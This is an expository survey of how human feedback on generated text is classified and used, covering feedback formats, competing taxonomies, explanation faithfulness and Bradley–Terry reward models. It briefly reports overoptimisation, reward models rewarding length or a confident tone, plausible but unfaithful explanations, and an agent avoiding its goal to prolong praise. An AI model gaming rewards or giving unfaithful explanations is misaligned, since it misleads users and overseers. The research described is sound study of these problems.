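# Human feedback in text generation: how it is classified, and its use for quality and for explanation

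## Human feedback on generated text and its two uses

In text generation, human feedback means the judgements, comments and corrections people give on machine-generated text. Developers use it to make chat assistants, translation systems and summarisers write better. A smaller line of research uses it to make systems explain to readers why an answer is right or wrong, or why the system gave it. The same feedback often serves both purposes. Researchers use "explanation" to mean several different things.

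### Generators and automatic metrics

A generator is the model that writes the text people judge. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines it as a function M : X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible texts. For a summariser, X contains documents and Y contains summaries. For a chatbot, X contains conversations so far and Y contains possible replies. Most generators are probability distributions, P(y | x), which assign a probability to every text y given an input x, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to make a large collection of existing text as probable as possible. Much of that text comes from the internet, including its errors and abuse, and the training objective does not favour true or helpful sentences over common ones.

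Developers need to measure the quality of generated text, and automatic metrics are a cheap way to do it. Older metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words or word sequences that the output shares with a reference text written by a person. These counts don't reflect how serious an error is. In one of the survey's examples, a machine translates a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". Six of the eight words match, and in a simple word count the reversed meaning lowers the score no more than the grammar mistake. The same intent can also be expressed in many ways, as the preprint of *Bridging the Gap* points out, so a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference gets a poor score.

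How closely such metrics match human judgement depends on the task. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) gives a correlation of about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries, and above 0.9 for metrics that learn from human ratings on translation between well-resourced languages. For literary translation by language models, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a systematic review in which overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of the seven studies that reported both metric scores and human judgements.

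Word overlap can still agree with human ratings better than a language model does. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of metrics with human ratings, using scores that roughly reflect how often a metric and a human put two translations in the same order. The language model GPT-4.1 did best at ranking whole translation systems, scoring 0.849 against 0.770 for BLEU. On single passages, however, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, below both BLEU at 0.543 and chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, at 0.554. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it. None of the passage-level scores is impressive, given that a control metric that uses only the translation, without the original or a reference, scored 0.494.

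### Feedback as a function

Fernandes and colleagues define human feedback as a family of functions. Each function h takes an input and one or more outputs, and returns some feedback:

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

The set F depends on the feedback format, the form the judgement takes. If raters (the people who give feedback, whether hired or ordinary users) only mark one output as good or bad, n is 1 and F is {0, 1}. If they rank several outputs, F is the set of possible orderings, and if they write comments, F is a set of texts. The input can be empty, since a person can judge whether a sentence is fluent without knowing what prompted it. Format is the first of the four axes the survey uses to classify the field. The others are objective, use and modelling.

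Fernandes and colleagues call the definition a simplification, and it mainly leaves out the person giving the feedback. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much that person matters in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of model responses. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Averaging can hide these disagreements. The dataset's six models ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels, although Jha calculates that a ranking of twenty models would almost certainly change somewhere.

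The same rater can also judge the same pair differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the second figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

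The definition also excludes settings in which people and the model interact during learning, such as active learning, where an algorithm selects which examples people label next.

People cannot judge every output of a widely used system, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would score an output. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit the reward model to the pooled comparisons. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while people's real opinion of the text falls. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that it assumes conflicting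 judgements are noisy readings of one true preference. But people may also disagree because a text is ambiguous or because their values differ, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that in such cases the way developers pool the judgements determines which interpretations the system can still learn from.

### One poor answer, five kinds of feedback

*Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents FeedbackQA, a dataset in which crowdworkers judged a system's answers to questions about Covid-19. For the question "What are the restrictions to travelers landing in the US?", the system gave a passage that shares many keywords with the question but does not answer it. The passage says that pilots must report illnesses and deaths to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before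 they arrive. It also describes how health authorities trace people exposed to a sick traveller, and advises passengers to leave their contact details with the airline.

The system found this passage on an official website rather than writing it, so the system is not a generator in the strict sense. The function h still applies, because it takes only a question and a text. The table gives five judgements a rater could make. The comment paraphrases one in the dataset, and the other four judgements are illustrations.

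| Format | What the rater gives | Use for quality | Use for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "Bad", the lowest of four labels | Lowers this passage for this question | Slight, since it carries no reason |
| Ranking | A passage on entry rules placed above the one on pilots | Trains a reward model to favour the first | Slight, for the same reason |
| Comment | The question is about restrictions on travellers; the passage is about pilots' reports and airline notices | Guides a rewrite or a better choice of passage | Teaches a model to write such comments for later readers |
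| Edit | The text on pilots struck out, the current entry rules put in | Gives the system a better answer to imitate | Shows what was missing, but leaves the reason unstated |
| Highlighted phrase | The words on pilots' reports, marked as off topic | Locates the fault | Directs a reader to the evidence against the answer |

Quality feedback is feedback that developers use to make the output more accurate, more helpful or safer. Explanation feedback either helps to produce or improve explanations, or addresses the reasons behind an output. A judgement's format does not determine which kind it is. A bare score is explanation feedback if the rater is scoring an explanation, and the definition of h still works with the explanation in place of the answer. A detailed comment may be used only to rank a passage lower, which makes it quality feedback. Li and colleagues used their data both ways, to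 choose better passages and to train a model that writes explanations.

The main difference between the two uses is what counts as success. Quality feedback on the pilots passage works if the next traveller who asks gets the entry rules. Explanation feedback can work even if the answer stays just as bad, provided the traveller now sees that it is bad and looks elsewhere.

### Three things called explanation

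A rater's reason is their own account of why they judged an output as they did. The comment in the table is an example. The rater saw only the question and the passage, not how the system had matched them, so the comment is evidence about the passage and what this rater expected from an answer, but not about the system.

A model explanation is text or highlighting that a system offers as the reason for an answer, or as help in judging it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, studies three forms: highlights on the input, free text, and chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. One way to make a highlight is to delete or mask the input words one at a time, measure how much the model's output changes, and highlight the words whose removal changes it most. The result can look just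 like the rater's highlighted phrase, but the rater marks where the passage fails, while the model's highlight is meant to show which words drove its choice. For the pilots passage, these might well be "travelers" and "US".

FeedbackQA also has a model-written explanation for this passage. According to the explanation, the answer is irrelevant because the question asks about restrictions and the passage is about what to do when a passenger falls ill. The explanation is similar to the rater's comment, as expected, since Li and colleagues trained the model that wrote it on comments of that kind. A separate model retrieved the passage, so the explanation helps a reader judge the answer but doesn't show why the retrieval model selected it.

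Another kind of explanation describes what a model learned from feedback. Suppose that thousands of ratings like the ones above are used to train a reward model. The model might then give high scores to passages that answer the question, or to long passages that repeat its keywords. *RewardExplainer* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by prompting a language model for features that may account for a reward model's preference between two responses. Some candidate features are real merits, such as correctness or clarity, while others are shortcuts, such as needless length, formatting or a confident tone. The prompt specifies that the thing to explain is the reward model's preference, "not which response is actually better". Raters' reasons cannot show what the reward model learned. Even if every rater objected to irrelevance, the model might have learned to favor longer passages because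 the irrelevant ones happened to be short.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and decision utility

A model explanation can also be good in three separate ways, two of which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. A system that learns to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible text, but the text may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it carries legal weight without reflecting how the model reached its prediction.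 Sun makes the same distinction but uses plausibility to mean that an explanation is coherent and understandable, which is slightly weaker than convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. A rater's approval therefore measures plausibility. Researchers can still test faithfulness by experiment, for instance by erasing the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation simplifies what it explains, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than give a pass or fail.

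Decision utility is how much an explanation improves the decisions of the people who read it. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, state it in the terms of decision theory. A person sees a case x and an explanation e, and chooses an action a. The truth of the matter is s (their own symbol differs), and U(a, s) is the value of taking action a when s is true. The expected value of the decision is then

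V(x, e, s) = Σₐ P(a | x, e) · U(a, s)

where P(a | x, e) is the probability that a person from the intended readership chooses a after reading e. If a right decision counts 1 and a wrong one 0, V is simply the probability that the reader decides correctly. For the pilots passage the choice is to accept or reject, and the right decision is to reject. If, say, six readers in ten reject the passage unaided and eight in ten do so after reading an explanation, the explanation has added 0.2. The formula has no term for whether readers liked the explanation, and none for whether it matches the workings of the model.

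An explanation can have decision utility, meaning that it helps users do their task better, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust correct answers more often and do better at their task.

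## How the main surveys classify feedback

The function h puts no structure on F, the set of possible feedback. Several surveys classify that feedback, but they use different categories because they have different purposes. Some classify feedback by how developers use it, others by how people give it, and one covers only feedback given in response to a model's explanation. The surveys therefore label the comment on the pilots passage, "this is about pilots, not travellers", differently, and some of the labels contradict each other.

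### What developers do with a judgement

The survey by Fernandes and colleagues classifies feedback along four axes: its format, its objective, when developers use it, and how they model it. The preprint states these axes as questions, and the version published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in December 2023 keeps the same four.

The main formats are scores, rankings and natural language. Less common formats include edits, separate scores for several aspects of a text, and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and give its type and severity. In the mistranslation about Portuguese food, a translator would mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A single score of 0.7 for the whole sentence does not show the type or severity of either error.

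The survey lists two objectives for feedback, helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness includes accuracy, relevance and following instructions, while harmlessness means avoiding toxic text and dangerous information. Fernandes and colleagues mostly set aside honesty, another objective in the literature, because none of the works they reviewed addressed it directly.

Developers can use feedback to change the generator's parameters during training, or they can use it while the finished generator is producing text. In the second case, they might store raters' comments and add a relevant one to the prompt when a similar question arrives. On the modelling axis, developers either use people's judgements directly or first train a model, such as a reward model, to predict them.

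These axes are useful to a developer who already has feedback and wants to know what others have done with the same kind. They are less useful for describing the feedback itself. Use and modelling depend on decisions that developers make after the rater has finished, so nobody can place the pilots comment on those two axes by reading it. All written comments also have the same format, whether they name a fault, supply the right answer or only complain.

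*Let Me Teach You* (2023) uses research on teaching to divide written feedback further. It distinguishes four areas of content, such as the learner's status, and ten dimensions of form, such as the level of detail and the style of language. The person giving the feedback can control all of these, so the scheme is most useful for writing instructions for raters.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from verbal feedback, divides training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. At one end, developers train a model on triples (x, v, a*), where x is the input, v is a critique of an initial response and a* is the revised response. At the other end, they reduce the verbal judgement to a single number. Keeping the whole critique preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

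A different problem with the objective axis is that many papers don't state an objective clearly. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper's objective from its title and abstract, and the most common label was "underspecified", though some of those papers may state an objective in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska also distinguish the behaviour that developers want, such as less toxic text, from the values or norms that make it desirable. A choice between "helpful" and "harmless" does not capture that distinction.

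### Three conclusions from 2023

In their preprint, Fernandes and colleagues concluded that, as of 2023, developers underused most feedback formats. Developers trained mainly on rankings and scores, although written comments can carry much more information. The preprint also concluded that the benefit seemed to come from the feedback itself rather than the method of using it. Many methods improved on systems that had no feedback, and some simple ones appeared to match or outperform RLHF, but nobody had yet run a large comparison.

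Finally, they considered it unclear how much human feedback developers need. Feedback from AI models had worked well, and some recent work suggested that a small set of high-quality written examples might make feedback unnecessary. But the survey also cites a 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that reward models trained on fewer than 1,000 comparisons performed close to chance, whatever their size.

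The published version omits the question of how much feedback is necessary. Fernandes and colleagues instead describe a trade-off between the effort of building a dataset and the reliability of its judgements, and suggest that expert and diverse raters can be worth the cost when the stakes are high. The published version contains no new evidence that would settle the question, so it is safest to treat it as still open at the end of 2023.

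Research on written feedback has since grown, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* sorts the methods of training on it into four groups. Preference data are still important. Dönmez and Falenska place 75 of the 281 papers in their survey in a group that treats alignment as combining and optimising preferences, and note that the availability of preference data shapes this work.

### How a person gives it

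Two surveys of reinforcement learning describe the act of giving feedback in more detail. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write more about control tasks, such as robotics, than about language models, and they concentrate on feedback that trains a reward model. They describe each type of feedback by six attributes:

- Arity is the number of outputs in one judgement. A score concerns one output (unary), and a comparison concerns two or more.
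- Involvement is whether the person observes an output, produces one, or shares in producing it.
- Granularity is how much behaviour the judgement covers, from a single step to a whole episode.
- Abstraction separates judgements on a raw output from judgements on a feature of it, such as its topic.
- Intent can be to evaluate, to instruct or to describe. It is "literal" when the person is simply pursuing their own goal rather than teaching the system.
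- Explicitness depends on purpose. Feedback is explicit if the person communicates in order to give feedback, and implicit if it is a side effect of something else they are doing.

Most of these attributes involve a trade-off. Ranking many outputs yields more information than comparing two, but takes more mental effort. Judging a whole episode gives the person more context, but the system must then infer which part led to the judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues use the attributes to profile eleven classes of feedback, and offer the profiles as a starting point for deciding which feedback to collect. Written comments are unary, observed, descriptive and explicit, at any granularity and any level of abstraction.

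*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions, in a scheme also intended for people who design feedback interfaces. Metz and colleagues began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on reinforcement learning, and then ran a keyword search of work from 2008 to 2024. The final survey covers 141 papers. Four core contributors developed the categories, with one further session involving six experts, and required every paper on types of feedback to fit the scheme.

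| Dimension in Metz and colleagues | Possible values | Nearest attribute in Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Intent |
| Expression form | Explicit, implicit | Explicitness |
| Engagement | Proactive (the person volunteers it), reactive (the system asks) | None |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative to another output | Arity |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | Abstraction |
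| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Involvement |
| Temporal granularity | Single step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Granularity |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | None |
| Feedback exclusivity | Single source, mixed with other sources | None |

Kaufmann and colleagues based their attributes on a 2023 version of the framework by Metz and colleagues, so the overlap between the two does not independently confirm that these are the right categories. Kaufmann and colleagues added co-generation and literal intent, and broadened the contrast between absolute and relative feedback into the attribute of arity.

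Engagement is a useful addition for chat assistants. A user who volunteers a thumbs-down probably has a stronger opinion than a paid rater who must click something, and a user who gives no rating may be content. The meta-level, which covers remarks about the circumstances of a judgement rather than the output, is also useful. For example, a rater's admission that they know nothing about US entry rules helps developers decide how much weight to give that rater's other judgements, although it does not show whether the passage is good.

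Neither scheme records the content of a rater's reason. A rater might object that the passage "is about pilots, not travellers", or that it "describes last year's rules". Both schemes give these comments the same profile because each describes a fault in one observed passage, but the first problem requires a different passage and the second requires an update.

### Seven qualities of good feedback

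Metz and colleagues condense several dozen terms from the literature into seven qualities of feedback. Two concern the person giving it: expressiveness, which is how well the feedback conveys what the person intends, and ease, which is how little time and mental effort it takes to give.

Another two concern the interface. Definiteness is how well a system can measure the feedback together with its context and the person's uncertainty. Context independence is how little the judgement depends on the person, task and situation.

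The remaining three concern the model that learns from the feedback. Precision means that people give the same judgement when asked again, and unbiasedness means that their judgements have no systematic error, such as a preference for longer answers. Informativeness is how much the feedback adds to what the model has already learned.

A single format rarely has all seven qualities. The comment about pilots is expressive and informative, but it takes longer than a click, and its meaning depends on how the rater understood the question. A comparison is quick, and Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings to be the most consistent kinds of feedback.

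That expectation comes from an argument about how many options a person has, rather than from a test across formats. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that comparisons are not always consistent. The seven qualities are therefore more useful as a list of things for developers to measure than as a ranking of formats.

### Every judgement as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one formula for every kind of feedback. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to pick those with a higher reward. Its examples come from robotics. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. A row of aligned shoes by a door is also evidence of what people want, because someone took the trouble to align them.

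The approach needs a set of options C and a "grounding function" ψ, which links each option to robot behaviour. The link is necessary because only behaviour has a reward. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has none, but the routes that avoid the water do. The probability that a person chooses option c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · E_{ξ∼ψ(c*)}[r(ξ)]) / Σ_{c∈C} exp(β · E_{ξ∼ψ(c)}[r(ξ)])

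In the formula, ξ is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), and r(ξ) is its reward. E is the average reward over the trajectories that ψ links to an option. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. For generated text, an output can take the place of the trajectory.

If the options are two outputs, y₁ and y₂, each output is its own grounding, and the formula reduces to

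P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · [r(y₂) − r(y₁)]))

With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models to comparisons.

Written comments are harder to model. C becomes the set of comments the person could have made, and ψ links each comment with equal probability to every behaviour that fits it. Suppose a rater of the pilots passage could make only two comments, "this is about pilots, not travellers" and "this is too long". ψ links the first to passages about travellers and the second to shorter passages. Suppose passages about travellers have an average reward of 2 and shorter passages 0 for a rater who cares about relevance, and the reverse for a rater who cares about brevity.

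With β = 1, the rater who cares about relevance makes the pilots comment with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the rater who cares about brevity makes it with probability 0.12. A system that initially considered both kinds of rater equally likely should now be 88% confident that this one cares about relevance.

The framework's main advantage is that a system can combine a click, an edit and a comment into one estimate of what people want. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses it to model human feedback.

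The main difficulty with written comments is defining C, the set of alternatives the rater had in mind. Raters can write anything, so developers have to guess this set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. The grounding also discards the reason for a judgement. The formula treats "This is about pilots, not travellers" and "please give the rules for travellers" as equivalent because they fit the same passages, although only the first identifies what was wrong.

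### Feedback on a model's explanation

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, build their classification around explanations. They review work in which people inspect an explanation of a model and respond to it to help developers fix the model's faults. They started from a few pivotal papers and related literature, checked 234 search results by hand, and selected 15 studies.

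They sort the studies along three dimensions:

- Context covers the task, the model and the source of the fault, such as wrong labels or accidental patterns in the training data.
- Workflow covers the explanation, the feedback and the update. An explanation can concern one prediction or the whole model, and it can come from the model's own calculation or from a separate analysis afterwards. Developers can respond by changing the model's parameters, its training data or the training process.
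- Setting records who gave the feedback: selected participants, crowdworkers or a simulation.

The feedback may take eight forms: people correct labels, pick out words, adjust the importance scores of words, score training examples, judge features the model has learned, judge rules, show where the model should direct its attention, or explain their own reasoning. The form depends largely on the kind of explanation people are shown. For example, if a model displays the words that most influenced its answer, people can strike out the irrelevant ones.

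This is the only scheme here that records what explanation a person saw before giving feedback, so it is the best guide for a developer who wants people to correct a model's reasons. Its coverage is narrow, however. Thirteen of the 15 studies involve text classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories instead of writing them, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list feedback in natural language as a direction for future work. They also exclude studies that improve the explanations rather than the model, so the survey treats explanations as a means of getting better predictions.

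### One comment under seven schemes

Two surveys from 2025 mostly reuse or simplify the older categories. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* applies the six attributes of Kaufmann and colleagues to language models and again treats natural language as explicit feedback. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* divides feedback into evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit types. It also separates coarse feedback on a whole output from fine feedback on a part.

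The table shows how seven schemes would classify the comment "this is about pilots, not travellers" if it came from a FeedbackQA crowdworker who had to explain a rating.

| Scheme | Place of the comment | What the scheme cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Natural language, for helpfulness; use and modelling depend on the developer | Whether the comment should improve answers or help readers judge them |
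| Kaufmann and colleagues | Unary, observed, whole passage, feature level, descriptive, explicit | Which fault the rater named |
| Metz and colleagues | Descriptive, implicit, reactive, absolute, feature level, observed, whole passage, infinite choice set, mixed with a rating | Which fault the rater named |
| Jeon and colleagues | One choice among possible comments, linked to the passages that fit it | The rater's reason, beyond what it implies about better passages |
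| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | No place, because the rater was not responding to an explanation of the model | Comments on an answer alone |
| *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* | Guidance, which includes critiques; coarse | That the comment also evaluates the passage |
| *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* | Anywhere from full critique to single number, depending on the training method | Any use of the comment other than training |

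Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the comment both describes and evaluates the passage, so another reader could reasonably classify its intent differently under Metz and colleagues' scheme. The disagreement over whether the comment is explicit is more fundamental, because it comes from the definitions themselves.

Kaufmann and colleagues classify the comment as explicit because the rater wrote it to give feedback. Metz and colleagues define the dimension similarly, as whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, but they list natural language under implicit feedback, alongside gestures and physiological signals. Yet their example of a verbal remark to a household robot, "I was not satisfied with the behavior", is surely deliberate.

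The choice follows from their mathematical definitions. A translation function φ turns a raw measurement m, such as a click or a sentence, into a value that a reward model can learn from. Feedback is explicit if φ(m) = m, so that the system can use the measurement as it stands, and implicit if another model must interpret it first. A sentence is therefore implicit feedback, because it needs interpretation, for instance by a classifier that labels its sentiment −1, 0 or +1.

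An emergency stop gets opposite labels. Kaufmann and colleagues call it implicit feedback, because the person wants to prevent an accident rather than teach the robot. Metz and colleagues give pressing a button as an example of explicit feedback.

Fernandes and colleagues use "explicit" in a third sense in their list of datasets, to describe how researchers collected the data. They count FeedbackQA as explicit because its creators asked people for judgements, and rankings taken from Reddit and StackOverflow as implicit. The terms are similarly confusing for remarks that users make in conversation, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts as implicit even when the user tells the model how to correct its answer.

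Developers could avoid the problem by recording separately whether the person meant to give feedback and whether a system needs to interpret it. The pilots comment was meant as feedback and needs interpretation, whereas an emergency stop is not meant as feedback and needs little.

The schemes also classify edits differently. Suppose a rater replaces the pilots passage with the current entry rules. Kaufmann and colleagues usually treat such an improvement as unary, meaning feedback on a single output, here the original, though they note that it could also count as a comparison. Metz and colleagues classify corrections as relative. Jeon and colleagues interpret the edit as a choice between the improved version and the original. The difference matters for training because a comparison teaches a model that the old passage was worse, while the edited passage alone only gives it something to imitate.

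The surveys use "critique" in different senses. Kaufmann and colleagues use it to mean a judgement of one piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, while *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* uses it to mean a written text.

### Where explanation falls

None of the schemes has a category for feedback aimed at improving explanations. The preprint by Fernandes and colleagues lists "natural language explanations" as a feedback format, but these are the rater's reasons, not a model's explanations. It also describes asking raters to justify their rankings as a form of quality control, because this can reduce bias and make the judgements clearer. Its list of objectives contains only helpfulness and harmlessness.

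Fernandes and colleagues note that the FeedbackQA dataset contains scores and comments, which Li and colleagues used to rerank answers, but do not mention that Li and colleagues also trained a model to write explanations for readers. One could class that work under helpfulness, since an explanation that steers a reader away from a bad answer is helpful. But classifying by objective would then no longer distinguish using feedback to produce better answers from using it to write better warnings about bad ones.

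In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, the type of feedback closest to a rater's reason is "importance" feedback, in which people mark the parts of an input that matter. In one of their examples, people compared pairs of behaviours and marked the regions of the image that had influenced their choice. The researchers then altered the unmarked regions to create extra training data, assuming that the preference would stay the same. Importance labels cannot train a reward model on their own, and they show which parts mattered to the person but not why.

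Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback, which passes from human to machine, from explanations, which pass from machine to human. An explanation has to balance fidelity, meaning how accurately it describes the model's behaviour, against how easily people can understand it. Fidelity is close to faithfulness. Metz and colleagues leave explanations to the field of explainable AI and limit their nine dimensions and seven qualities to human feedback.

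The division works for the simplest cases, but explanation feedback often involves both directions. A system shows a reader an explanation, the reader rates it, and developers train on the rating. The nine dimensions can describe the rating, but not the fact that the rated text was an explanation of some other output. In FeedbackQA, raters give the model the same kind of sentence that the model later gives readers.

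The function h can still represent this case, with the question x and the answer y together as the input and the explanation e as the output:

h((x, y), e) → f

If f is a score, it records only plausibility, but researchers can use f to measure decision utility when it is the reader's decision to accept or reject the answer.

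## Scores, rankings and marked errors

Most of the feedback that developers train on comes without reasons. A rater scores an output, ranks several or marks a faulty phrase, and the developer has to work out what the judgement means for the next output. But feedback in these formats is quick to give, and a training algorithm can use it directly.

### Scores

A score rates a single output. The rater may mark it as good or bad, give it one to five stars, or place it on a continuous scale, as in the "direct assessments" that researchers use for translation. A good-or-bad judgement carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five stars at most 2.3 bits. But a score has an absolute meaning, so if a rater marks the pilots passage as bad, the developer knows to look for something else, however poor the alternatives were.

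Fernandes and colleagues note that reducing a complicated text to one number is a hard and ill-defined task, so scores vary a lot between raters. Scores may also fail to separate two outputs of similar quality. Judging a text on its own also invites anchoring, because a rater with nothing to compare it to may not notice that a better answer was possible, and may rate a mediocre one highly. People who train simulated agents by rewarding them also show a positivity bias, giving much more praise than blame. The agent can end up avoiding its goal, plausibly because reaching the goal ends the praise. This evidence comes from reinforcement learning environments, and the effect on text may be different.

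### Rankings

In a ranking, the rater orders two or more outputs for the same input. Four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking of four carries up to 4.6 bits of information and gives the developer six pairs to train on. Fernandes and colleagues report that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, which may be why developers favour them when they need enough training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and their method became a model for later work on RLHF.

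A ranking records the order of the outputs but not how good each one is. If a system retrieves the pilots passage and a soup recipe, the pilots passage ranks first, and the data look the same as when a good answer ranks above a slightly worse one. Some developers therefore ask raters whether the higher-ranked output was much better or only slightly better.

Training on inferred rankings can make a model worse. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers rankings from Reddit votes, counting a comment as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on this dataset, and all three scored lower on a test of helpfulness than they had before the training. Votes depend on a comment's visibility and humour as well as its usefulness, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's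 replies. Training on a dataset in which hired annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines gave steady improvement as the budget grew.

### Several aspects at once

Raters can also score each aspect of an output separately. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the post, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their largest model trained on human feedback received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for a model of the same size without that training and 23% for the summaries that Reddit users had written. The model trained on feedback scored better on every aspect, especially coverage, which a plain comparison could not have revealed.

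To combine the separate scores into one number again, a developer has to choose how much each counts, because the raters haven't given any weights. That choice can decide which text ranks higher. Suppose one summary scores 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, by 0.85 to 0.80. If relevance counts three times as much as fluency, the second ranks higher, by 0.85 to about 0.78.

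One solution is to treat an aspect, such as safety, as a requirement. For LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, raters judged whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. The finished system drops any candidate reply whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, however interesting it is.

### Marked errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes the most work, because the translator has to mark every faulty span and give its type and severity. But when two translators disagree, they can at least see which words they disagree about.

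Developers usually add up the marked errors to get a single score. A common weighting deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, so the translation about Portuguese food, which has one of each, loses six. A translation that keeps the praise for the food but has six minor grammatical errors also loses six. The total discards most of the detail that justifies the expense of marking errors.

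Marking spans also works better for some faults than for others. An answer that leaves out the entry rules has no words to mark, and a rater who judges the whole pilots passage irrelevant can only mark all of it. Fernandes and colleagues call MQM the standard for evaluating translations, but they also found it to be one of the formats underused for improving generators.

### From comparisons to a reward model

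A reward model gives a number r(x, y) to an output y for an input x. Raters supply only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the numbers to the choices. The usual rule is again the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between the two rewards matters. With y₊ for the preferred output and y₋ for the rejected one, it becomes

P(y₊ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

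The logistic sigmoid σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1.

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of one such term for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. What remains is a loss for each pair:

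L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to a passage with the entry rules and 0.4 to the pilots passage, and the rater preferred the passage with the entry rules. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater had preferred the pilots passage, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17.

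The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)). It is −0.31 when the rewards match the rater's ranking and −0.69 when they reverse it, so training pushes the gap up more than twice as strongly when the order is wrong.

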